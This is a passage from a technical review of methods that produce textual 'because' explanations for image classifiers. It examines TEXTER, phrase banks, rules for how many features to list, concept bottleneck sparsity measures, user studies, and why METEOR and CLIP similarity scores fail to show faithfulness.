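GPT-2, an early language model, generates the sentence. At each step it proposes 512 possible next words, and the system maps each resulting text into the classifier's space and measures its similarity to the picture's features. The system then adjusts a few extra inputs to GPT-2 to make words with a high similarity more likely. It runs twenty rounds, each producing one sentence, and uses CLIP to pick the sentence that best fits the photograph. The whole process takes about 35 seconds. It produced the "this is a volcano because ..." sentence about the turtle, which mentions lava flows and a red glow.

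Unlike Text-To-Concept, this method uses the weights that produced the label, but this makes it partly circular. The classifier predicts "volcano" when the picture's features match the volcano weights best, and the small network has learned to map text about volcanoes close to those weights. "Lava" is therefore likely to score well for any picture with that label, even if nothing in it is red. The training pairs contain only class names, so they don't connect the words "red glow" with the classifier's response to red. Those words may have come from CLIP's final choice, which favours sentences that describe the photograph. The sentence could still be right about the turtle, but the method provides only weak evidence that it is.

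The failures that Sammani and Deligiannis report suggest that associations between words shape the output. Their system explained the label "pill bottle" by caffeine and garlic powder, which they trace to jars in the background and to words near "jars" in the text space. In another test, they left 100 class names out of the training and checked whether the network could supply the missing weights. When choosing among 1,000 classes, ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, correctly classified 33% of the pictures from those 100 classes with the supplied weights, and the larger BEiT-L classified 11% correctly. The network never saw the reasons in training either, so their positions in the text space are probably rough too.

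The same paper includes a version with a phrase bank. When BEiT-L correctly labelled an image "tench", the closest phrase was "10 legs", with a rescaled similarity of 98, compared with 42 for "fish". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the network, which cuts pictures into patches, treats pieces of fin as legs. If so, the phrase is a useful discovery. But a poor mapping of the words "10 legs" would give the same result, so the similarity is not enough to distinguish the two possibilities.

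In a further test of the phrases, adding the top 15 to the class name raised the accuracy of ResNet-50's mapped weights from 63% to 74%. Some gain was likely anyway, because the system had selected those phrases for mapping close to the features. The evidence for the full sentences has a similar weakness. Their average CLIP score was 30.56 for ResNet-50, against 28.53 for the best generator trained on a dataset of explanations, but CLIP had already picked the best of twenty sentences by that score. Another measure compared the classifier's features for the photograph with its features for an image generated from the sentence. On this measure, the new method scored 0.708 and the best trained generator 0.710.

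### TEXTER: matching a synthesised picture

Yamauchi and colleagues released a system called TEXTER in December 2025 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. TEXTER keeps the affine function and the phrase bank but tries to remove everything that did not contribute to the label before looking for phrases.

Integrated gradients first picks the six units that contributed most to the predicted class. TEXTER then synthesises a picture *x*′ that excites those units, by adjusting it over 512 steps to increase

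Σ over the six units *j* of *a*(*j*) on *x*′ − λ × *R*(*x*′),

where *R* is a penalty for unnatural pictures and λ sets its strength. The procedure also fixes how much coarse and fine detail the picture contains and changes only where that detail falls, which keeps the result closer to a photograph. Synthesised pictures tend to repeat one pattern, so TEXTER cuts out six patches, enlarges them and runs each through the classifier and the affine function. It averages their similarities to each of 130 phrases and returns the top three.

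For the cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots" where Text-To-Concept had returned "cushions". For the label "person" on the photograph with the car, it returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". These are much better reasons for the label, although "hairstyle" and "hair" are almost the same.

The synthesised picture reflects the decision only indirectly. The sum gives all six units equal weight, whether a unit contributed 3.0 or 0.9, and a unit that is easy to excite may dominate. Many units also respond to several things. If the goldfinch's plumage unit also responds to lemons, the synthesis may produce lemons, and the closest phrase would then describe something that wasn't in the photograph. In their later paper on FaithTrace, a method that ranks phrases by their effect on the class's logit, Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that synthesised pictures can contain elements that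 played no direct part in the decision.

### Does the classifier recognise the synthesised pictures?

If a synthesised picture contains the evidence for a label, the classifier should give it that label. Yamauchi and colleagues checked this for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two versions of TEXTER, one that picks ordinary neurons and one that picks units of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder has eight times as many units as the layer it encodes, and only the top 10% stay active on a picture.

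| Classifier | Type | Recognised, using neurons | Recognised, using autoencoder units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | convolutional | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | transformer | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | transformer | 8% | 89% |

Transformers split a picture into patches and pass information between them. According to the paper, their neurons mix many patterns, so a picture that activates six of them does not isolate the evidence for the class. Autoencoder units are less mixed, and using them raises ViT's recognition rate from 11% to 99%. TEXTER would be of little use for these two transformers without the autoencoder.

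The autoencoder lowers the rate for the convolutional networks. The paper describes their pictures as still largely comparable, but that is too favorable for DINO ResNet-50, where the rate falls by 31 percentage points to less than half. The appendix recommends treating a low rate as a warning that the explanations may be unreliable. By that standard, TEXTER should use plain neurons for this classifier.

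A high rate is necessary for the method to work, but it is less impressive than it looks because TEXTER chooses units that raise the logit of the predicted class and then pushes them up together. A successful synthesis should therefore nearly always produce that class. The synthesised picture may also have little to do with the particular photograph. If a classifier recognised one goldfinch mainly by the thistle in the photograph, a synthesised picture full of yellow plumage would still pass the test. For ViT with the autoencoder, the photograph and the synthesised picture nearly always got the same label, but their logits across all the classes had a cosine similarity of only 0.44. The six units also belong to the rebuilt layer, so they leave out the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

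### Similarity scores as evidence

To compare the phrases themselves, Yamauchi and colleagues put each method's three phrases into the frame "a photo of [class] showing [phrases]" and had CLIP measure the similarity between this text and a picture. The main comparison used TEXTER's synthesised pictures for 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC. The appendix repeats it for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and adds a comparison with the original photographs. These are the scores for ResNet-18:

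| Source of the phrases | Synthesised pictures, PASCAL VOC | Synthesised pictures, ImageNet | Original photographs, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEXTER | 0.2155 | 0.2333 | 0.3077 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.2086 | 0.2275 | 0.3135 |
| Random choice from the bank | 0.2065 | 0.2295 | 0.3043 |

Each method does best on the pictures it used to choose its phrases. TEXTER comes first in both comparisons with synthesised pictures, but it made those pictures and chose phrases that were close to them. Text-To-Concept chose phrases that were close to the original photographs, and it comes first when CLIP compares the phrases with those photographs. The scores are therefore evidence that both selection procedures work as intended, but we can't tell from them which phrases the classifier relied on unless we already accept that TEXTER's pictures contain the classifier's evidence.

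The margins are also small. On PASCAL VOC, TEXTER's phrases beat random ones by 0.009 for ResNet-18, and its largest lead over Text-To-Concept for any of the five classifiers was about 0.02. The paper's tables give no margins of error. The gaps are probably narrow partly because every text includes the class name, so all three methods share much of their score. The random phrases also come from a bank written for the predicted class, so most of them fit it reasonably well. On ImageNet's synthesised pictures, the random phrases scored higher than Text-To-Concept's for three of the five classifiers.

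Another of the paper's measures uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to draw a picture from the phrases, then compares the classifier's features for this drawing with its features for the synthesised picture. For ResNet-18 on PASCAL VOC, TEXTER scored 0.599, random phrases 0.573 and Text-To-Concept 0.570. This is somewhat better evidence because the similarity is now between the classifier's own features, but TEXTER's picture is still the standard. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that none of these similarity measures directly tests whether a phrase reflects what the classifier used. They therefore add a test that hides or reveals the regions of the photograph that each phrase refers to.

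### What a phrase bank leaves out

A system that picks phrases from a bank cannot give a reason that is missing from the bank. Yamauchi and colleagues name this as a limitation of TEXTER and warn that gaps in the bank can make explanations incomplete or biased. A larger bank covers more reasons, but it also makes it more likely that some irrelevant phrase will score well by chance.

TEXTER's bank of phrases comes from two models. GPT-3.5 is given only the predicted class and writes 100 phrases of one to three words about how such things usually look, including their typical surroundings. Qwen2.5-VL, which also accepts images, is given the photograph and the predicted class, and writes 30 more phrases for visible features that help to identify the picture as that class. Both models are therefore prompted for sensible reasons. If a goldfinch classifier had learned to rely on a photographer's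 watermark, neither model would be likely to write "watermark", and TEXTER would return the three closest phrases about birds, which would look like a normal result. The appendix suggests that uniformly low similarities or unstable rankings can reveal that the bank lacks a suitable phrase, but it sets no threshold for either.

Some phrases in such a bank describe things that can't be seen. Yamauchi and colleagues found that, for a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the older methods chose phrases such as "distinctive chirping sound". A photograph contains no sound, so the phrase can only have matched because CLIP associates those words with birds.

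The bank can also supply evidence for a wrong label. In one of TEXTER's examples, the classifier labelled a water snake "stick insect", and the explanation listed "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the classifier mistook twig-like pieces of the background for limbs. They may be right, but TEXTER might have returned the same phrases for a different error, because a bank written for stick insects will include phrases about antennae, and a picture synthesised to activate the units behind that label will tend to look like a stick insect.

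The odd phrase "10 legs" for the tench came from a general bank with phrases for many classes. A bank written only for the tench would probably have left it out, and the system would have returned something sensible about fish instead. Restricting the bank to the predicted class removes many irrelevant phrases, but it also removes the strange ones that might reveal a fault in the classifier or the matching. Almost any selection from a restricted bank looks plausible, even a random one.

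## How many features to show

A ranking of phrases by closeness covers the whole phrase bank, and a ranking of features covers the whole layer, so someone has to choose a cutoff. For every image, TEXTER keeps the three closest phrases, and the pipeline of Wojciechowski and colleagues keeps the top ten neurons.

A longer list omits less of the evidence that affected the classification, but readers may not finish it, and without numbers they can't tell a weak item in ninth place from a strong one. Later items also tend to be worse. In the FaithTrace paper, for example, scores fall as the list grows from one phrase to five.

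### Three ways to set the cut

The simplest rule is a fixed *k*, such as two or five items for every picture. A second rule lists each feature whose own contribution exceeds some threshold. A third lists the smallest set of features that together supply a given share of the evidence. In the goldfinch example, five features have positive contributions, which add up to 6.6:

| Feature | Contribution | Running total | Share of the 6.6 |
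|---|---|---|---|
| yellow plumage | 3.0 | 3.0 | 45% |
| black wings | 1.8 | 4.8 | 73% |
| conical beak | 0.9 | 5.7 | 86% |
| thistle | 0.6 | 6.3 | 95% |
| branch | 0.3 | 6.6 | 100% |

With *k* = 2, the sentence mentions the plumage and the wings and leaves out 27% of the positive evidence. For an image where ten features contributed 0.66 each, *k* = 2 would leave out 80%, but readers couldn't tell from the two sentences that the second omits more.

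*ConSim* (2025) tests explanations on language models that stand in for human users. Some of its explanations draw on 500 concepts, so it shows only those with a normalised importance above 0.05. In the goldfinch example, the absolute values of all contributions add up to 7.1. If each feature had to supply at least 5% of that total, branch (4%) would be dropped, and blue sky (7%) would be kept as evidence against goldfinch.

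A threshold works badly when the evidence is spread thinly. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) prints an explanation from LaBo, an earlier concept bottleneck model, for a photograph of a bird. Each of the top five concepts contributes 0.02, and all the others together contribute 41.25. A 5% threshold would return an empty list and a 90% rule would need more than a thousand concepts, so either result would show that no short sentence can explain this decision. A fixed *k* of five would hide this, because it would return a short list that covers only about 0.25% of the total.

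### The 90% rule in Interactive Naming

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) used the third rule. For each of 12 bird species, they attached a small network to a classifier. The small network compressed 4,096 numbers into five features and reproduced the species' score as a weighted sum of them, with almost no change in accuracy. The explanation of a picture was the smallest set of features that contributed at least 90% of the positive part of the score. For the goldfinch table, this rule lists the plumage, wings, beak and thistle.

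The lists were short, averaging between 1.2 features for the northern fulmar and 2.9 for the green jay, although a limit of five features per species ruled out long ones. Five annotators then looked at heat maps of the listed features, grouped similar ones and named the groups. For most species, they left between 20% and 40% of the listed features unnamed, and most annotators named every listed feature for fewer than half of the pictures. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues think one feature usually dominated the decision and the others were too weak to show a recognisable pattern. If so, a longer list adds features that are less important and harder to name.

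When a feature had no name, the system printed "other" instead of dropping the feature. Some of these unnamed features highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background, which the paper treats as a possible sign of a problem with the classifier.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Any claim to cover "90% of the evidence" has to specify the total, because the choice of total changes which features are listed. The first three features supply 90% of the net goldfinch logit, which is 6.1. The positive contributions add up to 6.6, and covering 90% of them takes four features. The absolute values of the contributions add up to 7.1, and covering 90% of them takes five features, including blue sky. For the question of why the classifier chose goldfinch over yellow warbler, the positive leads add up to 2.78, and the list is black wings, conical beak and thistle, without the plumage.

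Rules based only on positive evidence can make a close decision look clear. If blue sky lowered the goldfinch logit by 2.0 instead of 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the probability of goldfinch against warbler would fall from 88% to 63%, but the four listed features and their shares would not change. The omitted negative evidence can also be larger than anything on the list. Srivastava and colleagues show an explanation from LM4CV, another concept bottleneck model, in which the top concept, a long, straight orange bill, contributes 141.48 and the concepts outside the top five add up to −257.02.

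When a concept would be evidence against a class, its absence can count as evidence for the class. Some concept bottleneck models standardise their concept scores, so a concept that is missing from the picture gets a negative score. Multiplying that score by a negative weight gives a positive contribution, which appears in the explanation as, for example, "NOT a brown and white color scheme". In LF-CBM, an earlier model of this type, such items made up 23% of the top-five entries on a dataset of bird photographs, against 0.56% in VLG-CBM. They can be faithful, but a reader learns little from a list of things that the bird lacks, and they don't fit the template "because it has ...".

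### Near-ties and duplicates

Any cut can list one feature and leave out another that contributes almost as much. If a second photograph of the same goldfinch gave the thistle a contribution of 0.76 and the beak 0.75, a three-item sentence would name the thistle instead of the beak. Share rules have the same problem, since a target of 85% lists three features on the original photograph and a target of 90% lists four. Moving the cut to a nearby gap helps. On the original photograph, contributions fall by 0.9 between the wings and the beak and by only 0.3 at each of the next two steps, so a cut after the wings is less arbitrary than a cut after the beak.

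Overlapping features cause a bigger distortion. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has three units for yellow plumage, each contributing 1.0, instead of the single feature in the table that contributes 3.0. Black wings then ranks first, and the top two items cover 42% of the positive evidence instead of 73%. The 90% rule lists six items, three of which mean roughly the same thing. If the plumage were split into ten units of 0.3, a 5% threshold would drop them all, and the sentence would leave out the strongest reason for the label.

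Merging duplicates before the cut avoids this. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) merges autoencoder units whose names mean nearly the same thing, measured as a cosine similarity above 0.98 between the names' text embeddings. However, this relies on the names being correct. If two units are both named "yellow plumage" but one actually responds to lemons, merging them would produce a single item with an inflated contribution.

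### More than one short explanation can be true

A list of the largest contributions need not be the smallest set of features that settles the decision. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, search for that smallest set directly. They compare a case with a reference, such as a typical member of the other class, and define two numbers:

- SEV− is the fewest features of the case that must change to their reference values before the decision flips.
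- SEV+ is the fewest features of the case that, copied into the reference, are enough to give the reference the same decision.

In their example, a model rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference has a mortgage, a smaller loan and a bachelor's degree. Giving the reference the larger loan is enough to make it high risk, so SEV+ is 1. SEV− is 2, which can be achieved by changing either the loan and the housing or the loan and the education. Both explanations are equally short and equally true, so presenting one of them as *the* reason is the explainer's choice rather than a fact about the model.

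The measure often gives very short explanations, even for models that use many inputs. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, average SEV− ranged from 1.29 to 1.74 across four ordinary types of model. Importance rankings gave longer explanations. For a model of reoffending with seven features, Sun and colleagues changed features in the order ranked by two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, until the decision flipped. This took about half of the features on average. A highly ranked feature can fail to be one of the few that would change the outcome.

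All of these results come from tables of data, where a typical value for income or education is easy to define. The measure is most relevant for this kind of data, according to the paper. The choice of reference value is less obvious for a feature inside an image classifier. Zero is a common choice, but a feature may rarely be zero on real pictures.

With zero as the reference and only two classes, the smallest set of features whose deletion flips the label in the goldfinch example is black wings and the conical beak. Deleting black wings and the thistle instead leaves goldfinch ahead by 0.05. Keeping only the wings, only the beak or only the thistle is enough to preserve the label. Keeping only yellow plumage is not, because warbler then scores 3.2 and goldfinch 3.0. The explanation "This is a goldfinch because it has yellow plumage" would therefore name the feature with the largest contribution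 but fail to support goldfinch over warbler. "Because there is a thistle" would pass the test, with a contribution of 0.6.

Canizales and colleagues search for small sets of this kind in image classifiers, and most of the explanations they found contain eight concepts or fewer. When several sets of the same size exist, a system could either print two of them, joined by "or", or mention that others exist. Merging them all into one list would mislead readers into thinking the whole list is necessary.

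### Counting concepts per class

The number of features to show also depends on how many concepts the classifier uses. Finding more concepts does not guarantee a fuller explanation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) compared methods that discover concepts inside a trained classifier, letting each method discover progressively more. Four methods improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. Two others improved steadily and then levelled off, and the paper suggests that this is a natural point to stop adding concepts.

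For concept bottleneck models, Srivastava and colleagues count what the last layer uses. With *C* classes and *W*(*i*, *j*) for the weight of concept *j* in class *i*, their Number of Effective Concepts is

NEC = (1/*C*) × Σ over classes *i* of [the number of concepts *j* with *W*(*i*, *j*) ≠ 0].

The goldfinch table has six features with non-zero weights for both birds, so its NEC is 6.

They introduced the measure because accuracy alone cannot show that a model's concepts mean anything. Take a layer of *k* "concepts" that are just random mixtures of the *d* numbers that the classifier computes, with no training at all. If *k* is at least *d*, a last layer can undo the mixing and imitate any linear classifier on the original numbers exactly. With fewer concepts, the paper proves that the average squared error of the best imitation is at most

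λ × (1 − *k*/*d*) × ‖*w*‖²,

where *w* holds the weights of the classifier to be imitated and λ is the largest variance of the original numbers in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line to zero as *k* approaches *d*. A bottleneck with enough concepts can therefore classify well whatever names its designers give them, which is an extreme case of leakage.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, random concepts came close to the best possible accuracy when each class could use many of them, but their accuracy dropped quickly as that number shrank. VLG-CBM lost little accuracy. Its concepts come from an object detector that looks for each named thing in the training pictures. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average over six settings from 5 to 30.

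| Dataset and underlying network | Random, NEC = 5 | Random, average | VLG-CBM, NEC = 5 | VLG-CBM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 77.5% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 39.6% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 62.0% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| CUB birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 73.4% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

The bird dataset is an exception. Five random concepts per class reach 68.9% accuracy there, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary classifier and 53.5% for LF-CBM with its named concepts. The underlying network had already learned to tell these bird species apart, which probably makes it easy to recover the species from a few random mixtures. Limiting each class to five concepts is therefore not enough to show that the names matter.

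Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether the top five concepts are enough to reproduce the predictions of a model that uses many. In each model, they kept only the five largest weights for each class of bird and set the rest to zero. This changed 49% of predictions for LF-CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV. It changed only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, but that model already had about five weights per class, so almost none were removed.

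These figures are a good reason to distrust a five-item list from a model that spreads its decision over hundreds of concepts, though they do not translate directly into errors in "because" sentences. A sentence lists the top contributions on one picture, whereas the test kept the largest weights for each class and pruned every class at once. Srivastava and colleagues recommend training the model to use few concepts instead of cutting the list afterwards. The short list is then accurate, but it describes a new classifier, so this does not help someone who needs to explain an existing one.

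### Counting concepts per decision

A limit per class can be too strict when pictures of the same class look different. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet shows both peeled and growing in a field. The class needs concepts for both situations, although each picture needs only some of them. Their Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) therefore counts contributions on each picture. Let *u*(*k*) be the size of concept *k*'s contribution to a class, ignoring its sign, and let τ be the share to be covered. For one picture and one class, the count is

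the smallest *n* for which the *n* largest *u*(*k*) add up to at least τ × Σ *u*(*k*).

NCC is the average of this count over all pictures and classes. It works like the 90% rule, but it includes negative contributions and usually has a target of 95%. On the goldfinch photograph, the goldfinch class needs five features to reach 95% and the yellow warbler class needs four, so the average is 4.5. An explanation of a single label would use only the predicted class's count, which the paper allows as an alternative.

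De Santis and colleagues used NCC to compare their concept bottleneck model, M-CBM, with several others. M-CBM takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on an existing classifier, and GPT-4.1 names them. The researchers then train a new layer to predict the named concepts, because they regard each name as only a hypothesis about the original unit.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | M-CBM, NCC = 5 | M-CBM, average of NCC 5 to 30 | LF-CBM, NCC = 5 |
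|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 58.1% |
| ISIC skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% |

When M-CBM's decisions rest almost entirely on about five concepts, its accuracy is three to seven percentage points lower than the ordinary classifier's. Allowing more concepts recovers some of the loss, mainly on skin lesions.

However, a low count does not prove that the concepts match their names. De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with random words and still got nearly the accuracy of the ordinary classifier on birds, at an NCC of about 1.5. They attribute this to how VLG-CBM labels its training pictures. It looks for each concept only in pictures of the classes that the concept was written for, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. Such a model could explain a classification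 with a single phrase that covers 95% of the contributions but is meaningless. When they labelled each concept across all the pictures instead, accuracy dropped sharply with both random and real concepts. Even in M-CBM, real concepts had a clear advantage over random words only at an NCC of about 3 to 5, and from about 10 the two were similar.

### How many concepts people can handle

Srivastava and colleagues chose the limit of five in these comparisons so that users could inspect every concept without much effort, but they did not test other lengths on people. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested several lengths in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), with 125 participants recruited online. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. For each photograph, they ticked which concepts on a list were present, while the screen showed a score for each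 of four possible classes that changed with the ticks. They then guessed which class the model had predicted. Different groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth group saw example pictures for each class instead.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
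| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the correct class had the highest score, given the participant's ticks. Longer lists clearly took more time and led people to miss more concepts, but they made almost no difference to the last column. The differences there are tiny compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points). Canizales and colleagues correctly cite the study as showing the highest accuracy with eight concepts, but a lead of about one percentage point is weak support for eight as an optimum.

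In a second task, participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model and chose the length they preferred. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33%), followed by eight (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay below 32 concepts.

This bound is too loose for a "because" sentence. The participants worked with a general formula for each class and had to check a list that included concepts absent from the picture. Reading a "because" sentence is easier, since it lists only the concepts that the system identifies as present and contributing to the classification, but 16 reasons would still be strange in one sentence. The first task had no list shorter than eight items, so its results can't be used to choose between two items and five. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the paper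 notes that developers looking for faults may accept longer lists than other users.

### Letting each picture set the number

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes the number of concepts part of the classifier. The method starts with a large pool of sparse autoencoder units and an ordinary classifier that acts as a teacher. In each round, it takes the pictures on which the current small set of concepts reproduces the teacher worst, finds the regions that the teacher relies on but the small set misses, and adds the unit that best explains the remaining difference.

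A technique called nested dropout then trains the last layer to work with any number of these concepts. At each training step, the software picks a random number *l*, keeps the first *l* concepts, and sets the rest to zero. To classify a new picture, it can add concepts one at a time, in the order they were discovered, until the probability of some class exceeds a threshold. Two active concepts were enough to classify a gorilla with more than 90% confidence, and three were enough for a boxer dog. A polar bear needed five concepts to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

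If classification really stops there, the later concepts had no part in the decision, so a sentence that lists the active ones omits nothing the last layer used. This is an advantage over a list shortened after classification. The advantage is lost if the system takes the label from the full set and uses the shorter set only for the explanation, because a later concept might have counted against the label. Confidence is also a questionable stopping rule, because a classifier that is confidently wrong will stop early and give a short explanation for its mistake. And since the concepts come in the same order for every picture, the first ones may not be the most important for a given picture.

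The method also shrinks the total vocabulary. On five of the six image datasets, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the full autoencoder. It reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer on three of the easier datasets, but needed 135 on skin lesions. Stammer and colleagues point out that a person can check a few dozen names but not thousands. They also warn that because the method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, the small set will reproduce any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on.

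### What the sentence should disclose

For an existing classifier with a linear last layer, the share rule is the best default, with a maximum length so that the sentence stays readable. When the maximum cuts the list short of its target, the sentence should say so. Srivastava and colleagues provide a simple model for this, since their charts end with a line for the sum of all other concepts. Applied to the goldfinch with a maximum of two items, the result could read:

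"This is a goldfinch because it has yellow plumage (+3.0) and black wings (+1.8). These two features supply 73% of the evidence for goldfinch. Three weaker features add 1.8, and one feature, blue sky, counts against it (−0.5)."

The figures add up to the logit of 6.1, so anyone with access to the classifier can check them. If the features come from a sparse autoencoder and the label from the original classifier, the reconstruction error needs its own entry. Any constant that the last layer adds needs one too. If the last feature shown and the first one left out contribute almost equally, the explanation should include that fact, for example by naming the omitted feature. The 73% is a share of contributions and should not be presented as a probability.

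Phrase-bank systems can't report what share of the logit their phrases account for, because they don't compute contributions. TEXTER could report how much of the logit its six selected units supply, but that figure would describe the units, not the three phrases the reader sees.

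## Evidence from readers' ratings and from text comparison

Most readers of such an explanation have only the picture, the label and the text, so they can't check the numbers in it. Many papers still evaluate explanations by asking these readers to rate them, or by measuring how closely the text matches sentences people wrote about the same picture.

### Sentences that fit the picture and the class

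In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write "because" sentences for 200 species of North American birds. To explain the label "American goldfinch", the network mentioned a yellow bird, a black and white wing and an orange beak. The system feeds 8,192 features from a bird classifier and the predicted species into a text generator trained on human descriptions of bird photographs, but it does not rank or name the features.

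The researchers wanted each sentence to fit the picture and also to distinguish the species from others. "This is a white bird with grey wings" can be true of a photograph and still fit several species. They therefore combined two training objectives. The relevance loss falls when the generator gives a higher probability to each next word of a human description, given the earlier words, the picture and the species. The discriminative loss relies on a second network, which reads a generated sentence without the picture and guesses the species. Training minimises

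relevance loss − λ × expected value of *p*(correct species | generated sentence),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. For a bronzed cowbird, mentioning the red eye helps with that term, because it separates the cowbird from other black birds.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78. A version that was given only the species name came a close second, with 2.92, although it writes the same sentence for every picture of a species, so its sentences can't describe how the classifier handled a particular photograph. The label strongly influences the full version too. Given a picture of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", it mentioned colours that were not in the picture.

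Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, tried to fix this by checking each phrase. Their system generates 100 candidate sentences, splits them into phrases such as "red beak", and uses a separate model to search the picture for each phrase. A "phrase-critic" then scores each sentence on how well its phrases match the regions found. It learned from pairs of true and altered descriptions, in which "red head" might become "black head". The system discards clumsy sentences and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. According to the paper's table, human annotators found every phrase correct in 62% of the chosen sentences, compared with 52% without the critic (the paper's text gives 60% and 51%). In one failure, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the sentence described its beak as red.

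Even a perfect critic would only check the sentence against the picture. If a classifier recognised goldfinches by the thistles they sit on, "it has yellow plumage and black wings" would still fit both the photograph and the species. In their 2016 paper, Hendricks and colleagues separate introspection, which explains how a model reached its output, from justification, which explains why the visible evidence is compatible with that output. They chose justification because they expected it to be more useful to non-experts. Both kinds of sentence begin with "This is a goldfinch because", so readers can't tell which kind they are reading.

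### InterpNET and the METEOR score

To give the text generator more information about the classifier, *InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) joined the activations from all layers of a small classifier of birds into one long list. It then trained the generator to write from that list, using the same kind of human descriptions. The main measure was METEOR, which scores how well the words of a generated sentence match those of human sentences, with credit for synonyms. InterpNET scored 37.9, against 29.2 for the 2016 system.

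Barratt considered this substantial evidence that the activations contain a representation of the network's reasoning. His own comparisons suggest a simpler explanation:

| What the text generator received | METEOR |
|---|---|
| Image features and activations of two hidden layers, with class probabilities | 37.9 |
| The same with one hidden layer | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities only | 35.0 |
| Image features only (plain captioning) | 32.2 |
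| The same as the top row, but with three hidden layers | 31.7 |
| The 2016 system | 29.2 |

The class probabilities alone account for two thirds of the improvement over the 2016 system. They show how likely each species is according to the classifier, but not the reasons for its classification. A generator can do well with them by learning what people usually write about each species, and Barratt suspects that this version memorised a sentence for each class. Even the plain captioner beat the 2016 system, so part of the gap probably comes from differences in set-up. For example, Barratt reports ten human sentences per picture and Hendricks and colleagues report five, and a generated text is more likely to resemble one of ten sentences than one of five.

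Even a larger and cleaner improvement in METEOR would not have shown that the explanations are faithful, because METEOR compares two texts and does not use the classifier. Suppose two classifiers label a photograph "goldfinch", one because of the plumage and the other because of the thistle. If the human sentence is "a yellow bird with black wings", the explanation "a yellow bird with dark wings" gets the same high score for both classifiers. "A bird on a thistle" gets the same low score for both, although it is the faithful explanation of the second. The CLIP scores for TEXTER's phrases have a similar limitation, because they compare a text with a picture.

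METEOR is most misleading when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier labels a yellow warbler "goldfinch" because it mistakes a shadow for a black wing. A faithful explanation would mention a black wing, but this would lower its METEOR score because the people who described the photograph saw no black wing.

### A text generator cut off from the model

In the master's thesis *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) tested directly whether such scores depend on access to a model's features. One part of the system he used predicts an answer from a picture and a text. The other part, GPT-2, writes the explanation and normally receives the first part's features, the answer and the text. Ambsdorf retrained the system with some of GPT-2's inputs removed, on one dataset of questions about pictures and another in which the model decides whether a picture supports a statement.

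| GPT-2 receives | METEOR, questions | METEOR, statements |
|---|---|---|
| Features, answer and text | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| Features only | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Answer and text, no features | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| Answer only | 18.0 | 8.8 |

Removing the features did not lower the METEOR score on either dataset, although GPT-2 then had no access to the picture or to the model's processing of it. But the explanations got worse in ways the score didn't reflect. For example, one picture showed a person on a horse, and the statement to be judged was that someone was ordering an omelette at a diner. The full system's explanation was that a person can't ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. Without the features, GPT-2's explanation was that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

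Ambsdorf proposed a different measure, attribution similarity. It uses integrated gradients to score how much each part of the input mattered for the answer and for the explanation, then calculates the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. This at least involves the model. On the statements, the results for the text input followed the order he expected, with 0.65 when GPT-2 saw only the features, 0.52 with all inputs, and 0.45 without the features. On the questions, however, the version without the features scored 0.60, higher than the 0.49 for the version that saw only the features. Ambsdorf suspects that this dataset is too small for its 3,129 possible answers. A more basic problem is that two networks can rely on the same word for different reasons. Attribution similarity did not correlate with his versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness either.

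### The ratings of the 2024 pipeline

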